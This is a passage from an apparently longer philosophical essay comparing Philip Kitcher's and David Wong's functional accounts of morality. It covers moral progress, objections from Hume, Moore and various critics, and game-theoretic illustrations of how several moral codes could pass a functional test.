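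On Kitcher's own account, Woolman came to see the sale of a human being as an altruism failure. His contemporaries could see what slaves wanted, but they denied that ignoring those wants was an altruism failure. He could not prove them wrong, so he started a conversation about it and kept it going. The conversation was badly flawed because it left out the slaves themselves and relied heavily on appeals to scripture, but it helped to start a movement that eventually persuaded people to condemn slavery. For Kitcher, abolition was progress because it remedied an enormous altruism failure, and "Slavery is wrong" is true if the ban on slavery would survive all further progress.

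Slavery makes clear why Kitcher could not accept either of the two rejected rules, although applying the rules to this case is an inference from his account. Some planters used the leisure that slavery gave them to study, write or go into politics. If abolition closed off some of those lives, it would not count as progress under the strict rule. Under the permissive rule, abolition would count as progress, but so would the introduction of slavery, which opened those lives to the planters. To treat the two changes differently, as he wants to, Kitcher must give the slaves' wishes more weight than the planters' opportunities, and this weighting comes from his moral proposal as well as from the history. Allen Buchanan and Michael Smith raise a deeper doubt about whether the original function gives any grounds for condemning oppression.

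### What is likely to last

Kitcher expects the stable part of ethics to consist of vague rules that parents teach small children, such as that it is right to tell the truth and wrong to start violence. These rules have exceptions, and he thinks people may never manage to sort all the hard cases. His most detailed argument is about honesty. People will go on living together and needing information from one another to get what they want. As long as they do, lying to others will usually be a failure to respond to their needs. A rule against lying will therefore keep serving the original function of ethics, and progress will not remove it.

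The argument depends on its assumptions about human life. Matt Braddock and Alexander Rosenberg objected that if conditions changed enough, a moral truth might stop being true, or might turn out never to have been true. Kitcher accepts that honesty would lose its point among "fully self-sufficient angels", but says that such beings would have no ethics. He also concedes that he has made the case for only one rule and that some other familiar maxims may not survive, so the list of lasting truths could be quite short.

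Other moral questions may never have an answer. Kitcher says that if neither a statement nor its denial would stay in place through further progress, neither is true. Two traditions could then adopt opposite rules and both keep making progress forever without agreeing. He thinks such a difference would result from an unresolvable conflict between the functions of ethics.

The eldest child with a job offer abroad may face a conflict of this kind, though Kitcher does not discuss the case. Staying would respond to the parents' wishes, while going would develop the child's talents. Giving priority to the original function does not settle the conflict, because the child also has wishes, and parents who ignored them would also commit an altruism failure. One tradition might keep improving a code in which children normally stay, for instance by having siblings share the care, while another might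 keep improving a code in which they normally go, perhaps by making sure that old people are not left alone.

When a disagreement persists because people lack facts, Kitcher would let groups try out different ways of living. Each group can accept that the other's choice would be reasonable if the other were right about the facts. He adds that not every such experiment is permissible and that the community has to assess each one first.

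### From rules to conversation

Kitcher has since changed parts of this account. In *Afterthoughts*, he conceded that he had said too much about rules and too little about the stories and ideals that also shape conduct. He also agreed with Buchanan that the people in his imagined conversations voiced their wishes but did not reason with one another. In the abstract of a later lecture, *Ethics as a Human Project*, he named his principal errors as "my overemphasis on linguistic exchange and on the notion of altruism". He proposed to correct his history of ethics with the work of Patricia Churchland, Sarah Hrdy, Michael Tomasello and Kim Sterelny, who study the origins of morality and cooperation.

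By 2021 Kitcher was describing the original problem as "limited responsiveness", according to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*. The change is small, because an altruism failure was always a failure to respond to someone, and ethics is still a social technology for dealing with such failures. But the new wording makes the account depend less on showing that early humans had a particular psychological trait.

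Kitcher's book *Moral Progress* (2021) is mainly about method. He studies three changes he considers clear improvements: the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women, and the acceptance of same-sex love. In *A method for moral progress* (2022), a summary of this work, he says he wants such changes to become "less chancy and less bloody".

The method centres on an ideal conversation. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) sets out its three conditions: everyone who may be affected takes part, they have the best available information, and they treat one another with sympathy and as equals. The process begins when a person or group resents something that the accepted moral code permits. If the others decide that the complaint is urgent, they consider proposals until they find one that everyone affected would endorse under the same conditions. Kellogg (2022), in a review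 of *Moral Progress*, lists eleven principles of this kind. Under the ninth, a change in moral practice is progressive if people would keep it through an indefinite sequence of resolutions that such conversations would justify.

This differs from the definition in *The Ethical Project*, where progress meant fulfilling functions better. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* interprets the new view as a "pure" procedure, in which a change counts as progress only because the right kind of conversation would produce it and keep it. On that interpretation, the function of ethics explains why people need the conversation but is no longer a separate standard for judging the result. The villagers would have to decide how to divide their grain by asking what everyone, including the hungry family and the apprentices, could accept, rather than by consulting the function of ethics.

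Kitcher wants smaller, varied groups to come as close as they can to the ideal of a conversation among all of humanity, which he does not expect to happen. In an interview for Justice Everywhere, he told Julia Hermann that France's Citizens' Convention on Climate was a good start. The participants must take in other people's feelings as well as their arguments. In the earlier version of the method, Kitcher also treated the belief that a god issues moral commands as a factual error that spoils a conversation. Woolman would have had trouble meeting that condition, because he opposed slavery largely on the basis of what he thought God required.

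### The people who do not complain

A method that starts from complaints cannot help people who do not complain, so Kitcher separates two kinds of moral problem. In problems of exclusion, oppressed people protest and others ignore them. In problems of false consciousness, the oppressed do not protest because they have accepted their society's view of what is suitable for them. His main example is the restriction of women to certain roles. If most women in a society say they are content, even a sympathetic man may conclude that nothing is wrong.

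Kitcher's remedy is for a society to review regularly, even when nobody is complaining, which ideals of life it reserves for some groups and whether it can justify doing so. It should start with the restrictions that would cause the most suffering and confinement if the reasons for them turned out to be false. This is a sensible addition, but the reviewers will have grown up with the same ideas as everyone else. The review is more likely to work in a society that already has some dissenters or knows of other societies where women live differently.

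The philosopher Amia Srinivasan had raised a related worry about *The Ethical Project* in the London Review of Books. She pointed out that fascists have sometimes won elections, and that fear and false consciousness can produce agreement on bad ideas. Kitcher can answer that a frightened or deceived public does not meet his conditions. But the more he relies on ideal conditions, the less we can learn from an actual agreement about whether a change was progress.

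Srinivasan also wrote "The Limits of Conversation", one of the three comments published with *Moral Progress*. One of the commentators, whom Kellogg quotes but does not name, argues that much moral progress happened because oppressed people eventually seized some power from those who dominated them, and not mainly because the two sides talked. American women won the vote nationally only in 1920, after decades of campaigning and after many of them had taken jobs during the First World War, and not because men had invited them to discuss it. An official in St. Louis had refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter in 1872, and the Supreme Court's nine male justices then ruled against her. Woolman's conversation did not end American slavery by itself either, since that took a civil war.

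Kitcher accepts much of this objection. He had already written in *Afterthoughts* that past progress depended heavily on lucky shifts in power, when excluded people became too loud to ignore. He claims that progress would have been faster and better with the right method. The objection still counts against his belief that the history of these movements contains an approximation to the ideal conversation. It also raises the practical question, which he does not fully answer, of why people who benefit from an unjust arrangement would agree to talk about it. Kellogg thinks neither conversation nor power explains enough. In his view, long conflicts change people's habits and preferences, and sometimes the terms of the dispute.

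Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a further difficulty in the tension between including everyone and requiring the participants to be virtuous. A slaveholder should take part because he has a stake in whether slavery continues, but he does not meet the conditions for taking part because he does not regard his slaves as equals. If the others exclude him, they have decided the main question before the conversation starts, and if they include him as he is, the conversation is no longer ideal.

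### Ethics and economic policy

*The Rich and the Poor* (2025) applies the method to poverty, inequality and climate change without changing its foundations. Berkey, reviewing the book, reports that Kitcher wants representative groups of citizens to deliberate about policy, as in the "minipublics" that the political scientist James Fishkin has studied. Their conclusions would at least inform elected officials. Much as before, the groups should ideally represent every relevant perspective, rely on sound factual information and look for results that everyone can tolerate.

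The book does give more content to his idea of a worthwhile life. Kitcher adopts the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a policy by what it enables people to do and be rather than by total income or wealth. In The Inequality Podcast's *Philip Kitcher Transcript* (2026), he says that researchers should measure how opportunities are distributed across a society as well as the average. He complains of an "erosion of kindness", meaning that governments have stopped thinking about the well-being of all their citizens and care mainly about productivity. In the terms of his earlier book, they have neglected the original function of ethics. He still holds that human life goes well when people keep learning more about how to respond to one another.

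Berkey doubts that the method will work as well for global problems. The existing experiments took place within single countries, mostly in small communities, where people share more moral assumptions and have less to lose by compromising. Future generations and animals cannot take part, so somebody has to imagine what they would say. Berkey notes that this requires the kind of solitary moral reflection Kitcher set out to replace.

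## From what morality does to what it should do

Wong and Kitcher both begin with what moral codes do and end with views about how people should live. Neither of them sets out the step in between as a formal argument, but it has roughly four premises:

1. Moral codes arose, or persist, because they solve a certain problem, such as how partly selfish people can live together.
2. Solving that problem is their function.
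3. A code that fails to solve it is defective as a moral code.
4. A code that is defective in this way should not guide how people live.

In the village whose code lets people accept help with the harvest without returning it, the generous households grow resentful. If the premises are true, the villagers should change their code, and they can work this out without consulting scripture. Only the last premise is about what the villagers should do. The premises about origin and function are factual, so new evidence could overturn them.

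### Rival accounts of the origin

Kitcher thinks people first made rules to deal with altruism failures. But rules may have begun as a way of eating together without disgusting one another, or of keeping poisons and parasites out of the group. Or they may be by-products of mental mechanisms that evolved for other reasons. For example, someone who finds the thought of sleeping with a sibling revolting may come to condemn strangers who do it, although condemning them solves no problem. These possibilities matter to Kitcher's argument because, if hygiene were the original function of morality, a code that kept everyone's food clean but let the old starve would fulfill that function.

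In *Kitcher's Revolutionary Reasoning Inversion in Ethics*, Clavien cites Patricia Churchland's view that there are many competing accounts of how ethics evolved and that no criterion completely rules any of them out. Clavien doubts that altruism failures are needed to explain how ethics evolved, since early people may just have needed more complex kinds of cooperation from which everyone gained. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues similarly point out that people can cooperate while each pursues their own interests and nobody gives anything up. They accuse Kitcher of stretching "altruism failure" to cover such cases, and even people who neglect their own talents, on the grounds that the group loses by it. They would describe morality's original function more broadly, for example as promoting social coordination.

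In *Afterthoughts*, Kitcher (2012) answers complaints of this kind by saying that the root cause of coordination failures is typically a lack of responsiveness to others. But two hunters who agree to meet at the big tree, and then wait at different trees, have failed to coordinate even though each was trying to do what the other wanted. They need a clearer convention, not more concern for each other. A code with efficient conventions and very little kindness might pass the functional test if morality's function is coordination, but fail it if the function is to remedy altruism failures.

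O'Connor and colleagues also object that Kitcher's history is speculative, especially his picture of people agreeing on rules around a fire. They cite work in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when individuals interact repeatedly. This work shows that a group can come to follow rules that nobody discussed. Mantzavinos (2012), in *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, imagines a student raising the same doubt with Kitcher. The student prefers the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that people copied successful individuals and that groups with useful rules outgrew the others. When Kitcher's character says he is offering only a possible history, the student replies that it is also possible that groups with a norm of equality did best because invisible angels helped them.

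### How possibly and how actually

Kitcher's defence depends on distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A "how possibly" explanation describes one way something could have happened, given what we know about evolution and human social life. This is enough to answer someone who thinks only a god could have given people morality, because one possible natural route shows that a god was not necessary. A "how actually" explanation describes what did happen, so it needs evidence against the alternatives. Kitcher says his critics confuse the parts of his history that are merely possible with the parts he has evidence for. He concedes that if the whole history were merely possible, it would be "quite illegitimate" to draw conclusions from it about the nature of ethics.

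Kitcher does have evidence for several parts of his account. Early written documents contain large bodies of rules, while our remote ancestors had none. Ethnographers have watched hunter-gatherers discuss how to live together, and the anthropologist Richard Lee documented the elaborate methods the !Kung use to keep one another equal. Kitcher admires the work in game theory but says it explains only how people came to behave nicely, not how they came to judge behaviour by rules.

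This evidence makes Kitcher's history credible, but it does not establish that people first made rules to remedy altruism failures. Rules could be a good remedy for such failures and still have begun for another reason. Similarly, many people keep a dog to guard the house, but this does not show that anyone first tamed wolves for that purpose.

Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that ethics is much older than Kitcher's estimate of at least fifty thousand years. Our ancestors took over a million years to get from the hand axe to an axe with a handle, and Braddock and Rosenberg doubt that the design was too difficult. In a small band, anyone who spent time improving axes and teaching others had less time to find food. Good ideas therefore kept dying out until bands had norms for repaying such people. Bands also needed norms to share childcare and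 to trade with non-relatives, as they did by about 120,000 years ago. Even language needed a norm of truthfulness, because speakers are often tempted to lie. On this account, people were following norms for several other reasons before altruism failures became a serious problem.

Kitcher replies that fifty thousand years was a minimum, and that an earlier date would suit him better. He adds that altruism failures were part of all these other problems, because a band whose members do not support one another will tend to break up, whether it is raising children or making tools. His reply about the date is convincing. The disagreement about function is also smaller than it looks, since on both accounts norms let people do things together that they could not do alone. That is close to the function Wong gives morality, so Braddock and Rosenberg's prehistory would fit Wong's account about as well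 as Kitcher's does.

### Whether Wong needs the prehistory

Even if we knew why people first made moral codes, we would not necessarily know what the codes are for today. Smyth (2016), in *The function of morality*, distinguishes three senses of "function" that people confuse: the effect a thing characteristically has, the effect that explains why it exists, and the effect it is supposed to have. White fur hides polar bears in the snow, and this explains why the bears are white. Suppose somebody moved some polar bears to the Amazon, and their descendants were still white after a thousand generations. The fur would no longer hide them, so something else would have to explain why they had kept it. Smyth concludes that we can infer a thing's present function from its past one only if the conditions that made it useful still hold.

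In the usual evolutionary accounts, morality emerged in isolated groups of 50 to 150 people who all dealt with one another face to face and were often short of food and in danger from predators. Smyth says modern Western societies do not meet these conditions at all. Kitcher thinks the situations are similar enough, because today's conflicts across the human population mirror the conflicts within an early band. Smyth accepts that we still live in communities and need to get along, but he thinks this description leaves out the conditions that were supposed to explain why morality emerged. He concludes that prehistory is weak evidence about morality's present function, not that morality has lost its original one.

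Wong can avoid most of this problem. He does claim that moralities emerge from human culture in response to the needs they serve, but people still have those needs. They still get tired of helping neighbours who never help them, and children still need steady care. Wong's arguments for reciprocity, accommodation and personal relationships depend on facts like these, which social scientists can check without evidence about the Stone Age.

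His requirement that a code be justifiable to the people it governs is an exception, because he derives it from morality's history as a largely voluntary practice. Without that history, he would need to show that moral codes now work mostly without force. He could say instead that they ought to work without force, but then he would be assuming a moral standard in order to derive one.

If Wong relies on what moral codes do now, he faces two further difficulties, both inferred from Smyth's distinctions. The first is that moral codes do many things. The same code may help neighbours trust one another, teach them to despise foreigners and protect the privileges of the old. Smyth thinks morality probably reduces social tension in some settings and inflames it in others, and he doubts that it has a primary function. Cain (2019), in *What is the Function of Morality?*, is also sceptical that morality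 is for facilitating cooperation, though Cain describes this as the dominant view in philosophy and cognitive science. Wong therefore needs a reason to single out cooperation from the other effects. If his reason is that cooperation is the most valuable effect, he has made a value judgment before applying the functional test.

The other difficulty is explaining how a moral code can fail. A heart too weak to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because that is why animals have hearts. If a thing's function were whatever it does now, the weak heart would have no such function and could not fail at it. Likewise, a moral code that made people quarrel would have unusual effects but would not be defective. Wong could answer that the function belongs to moral codes in general. Most of them help people cooperate, which is partly why societies keep teaching them, and we can judge the quarrelsome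 code by comparison with the rest. This answer relies on history again, but only on the history of why codes have lasted in societies we can study.

### Good of its kind and good

Biological functions attract naturalists because they seem to combine facts with standards. *On the Functions of Morality*, a Duke University dissertation, points out that what hearts are for is an objective fact, yet we apply a norm when we say that a heart malfunctions.

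But a thing can be good of its kind without being good, because its function may be bad. Suppose a gambler buys loaded dice and discovers that they roll fairly. They are bad loaded dice, and he could complain to the seller, but the people he plays against have no reason to want him to have better ones. Dice that came up six whenever he wanted would be excellent loaded dice, but he would use them to cheat.

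The same is true of natural functions. A man who has a vasectomy prevents part of his body from doing what it evolved to do, but this alone gives him no reason to regret the operation. A patient with a failing heart has good reason to want it repaired, but that is because he wants to live. We can learn from biology whether an organ performs its function, but we need to know something else to decide whether that matters.

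We can accept that a code which fails to support cooperation is defective as a moral code, but it doesn't follow that a code which supports cooperation is good. A pirate crew might have a code that divides the loot fairly, settles quarrels quickly and keeps everyone loyal, and the crew would rob more ships because of it. Calling a code defective also requires deciding how much failure is too much, because no code prevents every quarrel. Doctors can decide when a heart is too weak by asking what the patient needs to live, but people judging a moral code have to ask what kind of life they want to have together, and they may disagree.

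### Hume's objection

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality suddenly move from what is the case to what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. The fact that the villagers' code causes resentment does not by itself imply that they ought to change it. The premise that a defective code should not guide people fills the gap, because it contains the word "should". But that premise also needs support, and more facts about function will not provide it.

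Flanagan and colleagues think this objection holds naturalists to too high a standard. They note that Hume's warning takes up one paragraph, and that he then does moral philosophy for several hundred pages. They read him as objecting only to people who claimed to prove moral conclusions from facts. Naturalists instead argue from experience that some norms are more reasonable than others, much as scientists argue for theories that their data do not strictly prove.

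This answers the charge of bad logic, but not the whole objection. The villagers can learn from experience which norms lead to which results, but they also have to care about the results. Braddock and Rosenberg compare the uncontroversial part of Kitcher's argument to the advice that you ought to use a Phillips screwdriver if you are driving a Phillips screw. Hume would have accepted that advice, but it is irrelevant to someone who has no screws to drive.

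Flanagan and colleagues reply that human nature provides the aims. People need peace, security and friendship because of the kind of animal they are. These aims come from the motives of the species rather than those of any particular person, so a person may have a reason to pursue them without wanting to. They say this gives moral norms some "categorical" force, meaning roughly that the norms do not depend on what one individual wants.

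What the species needs may not give an unusual individual a reason to act. Most adults need seven or eight hours of sleep, but that gives someone who thrives on five no reason to stay in bed. The appeal to human needs is stronger when applied to communities. A moral code governs many people at once, and nearly all of them want peace and security. When they decide together how to live, they have a reason to reject a code that provides neither, even if one of them would not mind.

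Kitcher rejects the starting point of Hume's question, because nobody begins with only facts and then looks for a first moral conclusion. People grow up with a mixture of factual and ethical beliefs, and they revise both as they learn more. He compares this, as the philosopher Otto Neurath did, to repairing a ship at sea. He thinks we should ask how a group can sensibly change its commitments when it discovers something new. Chemists took about two decades to give up the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. They had no formal rule for deciding this, but we can follow their reasoning and see that it made sense. Kitcher thinks a history of ethics can change people's views in a similar way, by showing them that they have lost sight of what they were trying to do.

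This is a fair description of how people change their minds, but it does not show that the original function of ethics should have special authority when they do. O'Connor and colleagues object that Kitcher selects his own moral proposals by asking which ones fit together and continue what people have done before. Many harsh and simple codes also fit together well. And although we may have to start from the morality we inherited, that does not make it a virtue to stay close to it. They argue that we count the abolition of slavery as progress because it agrees with the values we care about most, not because it made our ethics more coherent or more continuous with the past.

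O'Connor and colleagues find a similar gap in Kitcher's account of how fear of punishment grew into conscience. Beating a man until he stops taking other people's food differs from punishing him because he deserves it for breaking a legitimate rule. They say Kitcher moves from the first to the second without explaining how humans came to think about what people deserve.

Clavien is much friendlier to Kitcher, but in a footnote she too says that ethical progress has normative force because smoother social relationships are desirable. If she is right, the villagers should change their code because they would be better off with less resentment. Knowing the function of morality helps them see what has gone wrong, but their reason to fix it comes from what they value.

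### The open question

G. E. Moore raised a related objection in the early twentieth century. If someone defines "good" as a natural property, such as being pleasant, we can still sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good. Moore thought this showed that the definition must be wrong, because nobody sensibly asks whether good things are good. Similarly, even if the function of a moral code is to remedy altruism failures, we can still ask whether it is good to remedy them.

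Braddock and Rosenberg clarify the question with two imagined futures. In one, a technology like cold fusion ends all scarcity, so altruism failures no longer do much harm. The norms against them would then have no function, but Braddock and Rosenberg expect most people to say that the norms would still be right. In the other, resources are so scarce that two people cannot both survive on what they have. If they obey a norm of equal sharing, they respond to each other perfectly, but neither takes the steps that would let one of them live. It seems reasonable to ask whether the norm is still good.

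Flanagan and colleagues reply that Moore expected too much from definitions. Hardly any ordinary word has a definition that covers all and only the right cases. Nobody has found one for "chair", yet we do not conclude that chairs are outside the natural world. They also think we call different things morally good for different reasons, so they do not need to say that "good" means "useful for cooperation".

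They are right that the functional argument does not depend on a definition. A person can say that failing at cooperation counts against a code without saying that this is what "bad" means. But people can still ask Moore's question as a practical one. The gambler's opponents know what loaded dice are for, and they still want to know whether they should let him use them. According to Braddock and Rosenberg, Kitcher responds to Moore's challenge by asking whether rival theories of ethics do any better, and he thinks they do not. Even if he is right, that does not answer Moore's question.

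### Whether "function" is already a moral word

Kitcher seems to start with plain facts and finish with advice. The student in Mantzavinos's dialogue suspects he manages this because "function" is "crypto-normative", a value term that looks like a factual one.

Kitcher admits that this is partly right. If the quarrels of early human groups were a problem for people in general, then someone who did not mind them would be abnormal in the way that a person with type 1 diabetes is. He is willing to call this idea normative, but he denies that it is mysterious, because we learn what is normal for human beings by observation, as we learned that they normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes. He also denies that it is a moral idea, which is his reply to critics who accuse naturalists of deriving moral conclusions from facts alone.

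Allen Buchanan argues that Kitcher gives ethics two different functions without noticing. Sometimes its function is to prevent the social harm that altruism failures cause, and remedying the failures is just a means to that. At other times its function is to remedy the failures, even when some other method would prevent the harm more easily. For instance, a group could keep the peace by frightening its weakest members into silence. To say that this group has failed, Kitcher seems to need a moral ideal of giving everyone's wishes equal weight. Kitcher replies that he assumes no such ideal. He argues that the members of early human bands all needed one another, so they could not in fact have solved their problem without attending to everyone's wishes.

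This clears Kitcher of assuming a moral premise without saying so. But if the function of ethics is normative only in the way that health is, then a defective moral code is like a diseased organ, and people still need a reason to want to repair it. His answer to Buchanan also depends on conditions that held in small bands but often don't hold in large states, which can ignore some of their members and still function.

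### People who reject the whole project

Philosophers have imagined people who would be unmoved by any of this. Thrasymachus, in Plato's *Republic*, says that justice is only what benefits the stronger. Hume describes a "sensible knave" who thinks honesty is a good general rule but cheats whenever it is safe. Nietzsche's free spirit wants to leave inherited morality behind.

Kitcher does not think he has to convert this kind of sceptic. In a passage Smith quotes, he says the sceptic has "an inability to appreciate how central the ethical project is to human life". He adds that followers of Kant can do no better, because the sceptic does not care if they call him irrational.

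O'Connor and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the knave also won't care if Kitcher calls him inhuman, and the free spirit will say that a new and perhaps inhuman form of life is exactly what he had in mind. They compare the problem to Hume's doubts about whether past experience justifies our expectations about the future. Nobody can live without such expectations, but that does not show they are justified. Similarly, people may be unable to give up ethics even if they have no proof of its authority.

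These characters, however, are not equally troublesome for judging moral codes. The knave does best when everyone else is honest, so he has reason to want his neighbours to live by a code that works, and disagrees only about whether he should follow it himself. Thrasymachus is a more serious problem, because a strong person may prefer a code that serves the strong. The free spirit may not want the benefits of cooperation at all. This comparison is an inference from their positions. It suggests that the functional test needs the agreement of people who have the power to choose a different code, even if it doesn't need that of every possible sceptic.

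Smith thinks Kitcher gives up too early on the Kantians. In the version Smith prefers, the function that matters is that of an agent, which is to realise its desires. An ideal agent would be able to learn what the world is like and to get what it wants, whatever that is. These abilities can conflict, as when somebody wants to believe something whether or not it is true. Smith argues that an ideal agent would settle such conflicts through an overriding desire to protect its own use of both abilities, now and in the future. He then argues that it could not consistently protect only itself, so it would want to help everyone and interfere with no one. If what we have reason to do depends on what our ideal selves would want, anybody who refuses to help others is acting against reason.

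The step from protecting oneself to helping everyone is the hardest to accept. Smith concedes that one of his premises may be false, but he argues that Kantians can at least say what makes the sceptic irrational. If he is right, the standard for judging a moral code comes from what agents have reason to do, and whether the code produces cooperation is a separate question.

### Accepting the function and judging by attitude

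Smith also describes a way to accept Kitcher's account of the function of ethics without accepting what Kitcher says about moral truth. Smith uses Amia Srinivasan's distinction between explaining why people hold a moral belief and justifying it. The function of ethics might explain why a society has its rules without settling whether anybody should support them.

Non-cognitivists answer that further question by holding that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as approval of a norm, instead of describing a fact. On this view, a villager who says that people who receive help should return it is endorsing a norm and recommending it to the others. She might endorse it because it would keep the peace. But she could also condemn a norm that kept the peace perfectly, and Smith thinks there are real cases in which we should. Non-cognitivists can still call moral judgments true, as the philosopher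 Allan Gibbard has shown, if they do not mean that the judgments match an independent moral reality.

The student in Mantzavinos's dialogue recommends non-cognitivism too, because he considers it more modest. On his view, people would try to deal with their problems in ways that seemed apt to them, and philosophers would stop telling them what progress requires. Kitcher objects that non-cognitivists cannot explain what progress would be. If moral judgments express emotions, non-cognitivists have to explain why later emotions are more apt than earlier ones, and Kitcher has not found an explanation in Gibbard or anyone else.

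Smith replies that the demand is ambiguous. If progress means removing obstacles to cooperation, non-cognitivists can borrow Kitcher's explanation: the apt emotions are those that lead people to adopt rules that keep them cooperating. Non-cognitivists need not approve of such progress in every case. If progress means getting closer to the moral truth, they can say which emotions they endorse and argue for them as anyone would. Kitcher wanted a standard outside people's present attitudes, and Smith does not provide one. But O'Connor and colleagues think Kitcher does not have one either. They would rather defend their values openly as their own than claim that the history of ethics supports them.

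Wong can accept much of this, since he worded his definition of relativism to allow that moralities may be justified without being true. The premise that a defective code should not guide people would then express a commitment to cooperation, which most people share. That commitment would give them a reason to reject such a code, but they could have stronger reasons to keep it. Members of a sect may know that shunning dissenters loses them friends and labour, and keep doing it because they believe God commands it. They can admit that their code serves the function of morality badly and still refuse to change it. To persuade them, a critic would have to argue that God commands no such thing, or that the people they have lost matter more than the rule.

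## Why more than one code can pass the test

Suppose the villagers whose households take help without returning it decide to replace their code. Wong thinks they can use the function of morality to rule out some replacements, but not to determine exactly which code to adopt. He told Marshall that testing moralities against the facts and the universal constraints reduces the number of acceptable ones but still leaves more than one.

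A universalist could agree that several codes are good enough but add that one of them is still the best. So Wong must also claim that no code is best overall. He says that no single coherent morality both fulfils morality's function and gives "optimal expression of all the things human beings value". A code that gives the fullest expression to family and community gives less to personal freedom, and vice versa. The villagers could therefore reject many codes, for lacking reciprocity or for some other failing, and still face a choice that the function of morality does not settle.

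### Two farmers and a harvest

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two simple games show how the need to cooperate can rule out some options and still leave people more than one.

In the first game, two farmers each decide every year whether to help with the other's harvest. If both help, each gains 3. If neither helps, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper gains 0 and the other gains 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year, each farmer does better by refusing, because refusing brings 5 instead of 3 if the other helps, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. So both refuse and gain 1 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had helped.

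The result can change if the farmers expect to remain neighbours. Suppose each farmer helps until the other fails to, and then never helps again. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a farmer gives to next year's gain compared with this year's. The year after next has a weight of *d* times *d*, and so on. A farmer who keeps helping gains 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A farmer who refuses gains 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Helping is at least as good as refusing when *d* is 0.5 or more. At 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.8, helping is worth 15 and refusing 9, but at 0.4 refusing is worth more and cooperation collapses.

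So two selfish people can cooperate without being forced, provided they care enough about the future. But never helping is also stable, since a farmer who helps someone who never helps back gains 0 instead of 1. An unequal arrangement can last too. Suppose the first farmer helps every year and the second only every other year. The first gains 1.5 a year on average and the second gains 4. The first farmer has reason to resent this, but if he refuses to help, cooperation ends and he gets only 1 a year from then on. By the same kind of calculation, both farmers do best to continue if they give next year a weight of about 0.85 or more.

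According to the folk theorem in game theory, almost any arrangement can last if people expect to keep dealing with one another, care enough about the future, and each get more from the arrangement than the least the others could force on them. For the farmers, that minimum is 1 a year. For larger groups, Kitcher cites a related theorem by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, which shows that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". Punishment can keep everyone in a group sharing, but it can also keep everyone wearing hats. Kitcher uses the theorem only to show that his history of ethics is possible, but it also implies that a code may last for centuries without being a good one.

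In the second game, the farmers must divide ten sacks of grain they grew together. Each claims a whole number of sacks. If the claims add up to ten or less, each farmer gets what he claimed. If they add up to more, the farmers quarrel and the grain rots. Suppose one claims seven and the other three. The second farmer would get nothing if he claimed four and would lose a sack if he claimed two, so he has no reason to change his claim, and neither does the first. The same is true of every split that uses all ten sacks, including those that give one farmer everything, since a farmer with nothing cannot get more by changing only his own claim. There are eleven such splits, and all avoid the quarrel.

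Adding a rule that each farmer must get at least three sacks excludes six of the eleven splits. The five that remain give the first farmer three to seven sacks. The rule prevents either farmer from getting almost nothing, but it does not determine which of the five splits they should choose. A minimum of four sacks would leave three splits, a minimum of five would leave only the equal one, and a minimum of six would leave none. Likewise, the number of moral codes that pass the functional test depends on how strict the test is. The game gives no reason for any minimum, so a defender of the test has to justify one on other grounds.

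### What the farmers do not disagree about

These games support the claim that several codes could serve morality's function. They do not show that several codes are right, because a stable arrangement can still be unfair. A universalist may say that only the equal split is just, even if the farmers could get used to other splits.

The games also fix what people want in advance, but a moral code partly shapes what they want. A farmer whose parents taught him to be ashamed of taking more than half might prefer five sacks to seven. Kitcher doesn't build his account on game theory, for a similar reason. He contrasts his approach with that of the game theorist Ken Binmore, whose players are rational egoists. In Kitcher's history, limited altruism changes what an animal gains from cheating, and so do alliances, because "you have to keep your friends".

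A more important difference is that both farmers want grain, whereas the eldest child and the parents want different things and disagree about which matters more. A number of sacks can't represent that disagreement, so Wong and Kitcher need other arguments that it has more than one acceptable answer.

### Two sources of plurality

Wong traces plurality to differences in how people rank the values they share. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, he discusses the conflict between free speech and relationships of mutual trust. Some speech frightens its targets into silence, so restricting it can protect both values. He thinks the right answer is fairly clear in some cases, such as when students hung a noose on the statue of the University of Mississippi's first Black student. In many other cases it is not clear, and two societies that care about both speech and trust may set different limits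 on speech.

He also thinks Western philosophers tend to overlook how many moralities put relationships first. Besides Confucian ethics, he mentions the Ubuntu ethics of southern Africa and the ethics of Native American peoples such as the Ojibwe. Western philosophers have argued mostly about whether the greatest good of the greatest number can outweigh an individual's rights. Both sides start from the individual, either by adding up individuals' welfare or by protecting their interests. Someone who knew only that debate could easily underestimate how many serious alternatives there are.

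Kitcher thinks plurality comes from conflicts between the functions that ethics has acquired. He compares ethics to transport, where the goals of shorter and safer journeys can conflict. One country might allow fast driving and keep improving its brakes and crash barriers, while another keeps its speed limits low and builds straighter roads. Both would make progress, and neither would have reason to think it was approaching the other's speed limit. Kitcher thinks moral traditions could differ in this way forever.

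On Wong's view, "The eldest child ought to stay" can be true in one community and false in another, whereas on Kitcher's, neither it nor its denial is true if moral traditions never converge on it. So parents who tell a child that it is wrong to leave may be saying something true according to Wong but not according to Kitcher. Kitcher's kind of plurality is also harder to confirm, because we can look for mistakes in two existing traditions but cannot know that they will never converge. He says only that we should recognise the possibility.

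Kitcher worries more than Wong does about having too many acceptable answers. If any change that serves some function counts as progress, there may be as many kinds of progress as there are functions to favour, and he wants to prevent pluralism from running "rampant". He therefore requires the parts of a moral proposal to fit together: its idea of a good life, its method of discussion and its account of what most needs fixing. He argues that a proposal can meet this requirement if it still gives priority to remedying altruism failures, but not if it abandons that aim. If he is right, people who share his starting point have fewer options than functional conflicts alone would leave them. Coherence is still a weak constraint, since two different proposals can each be coherent.

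### Moral ambivalence

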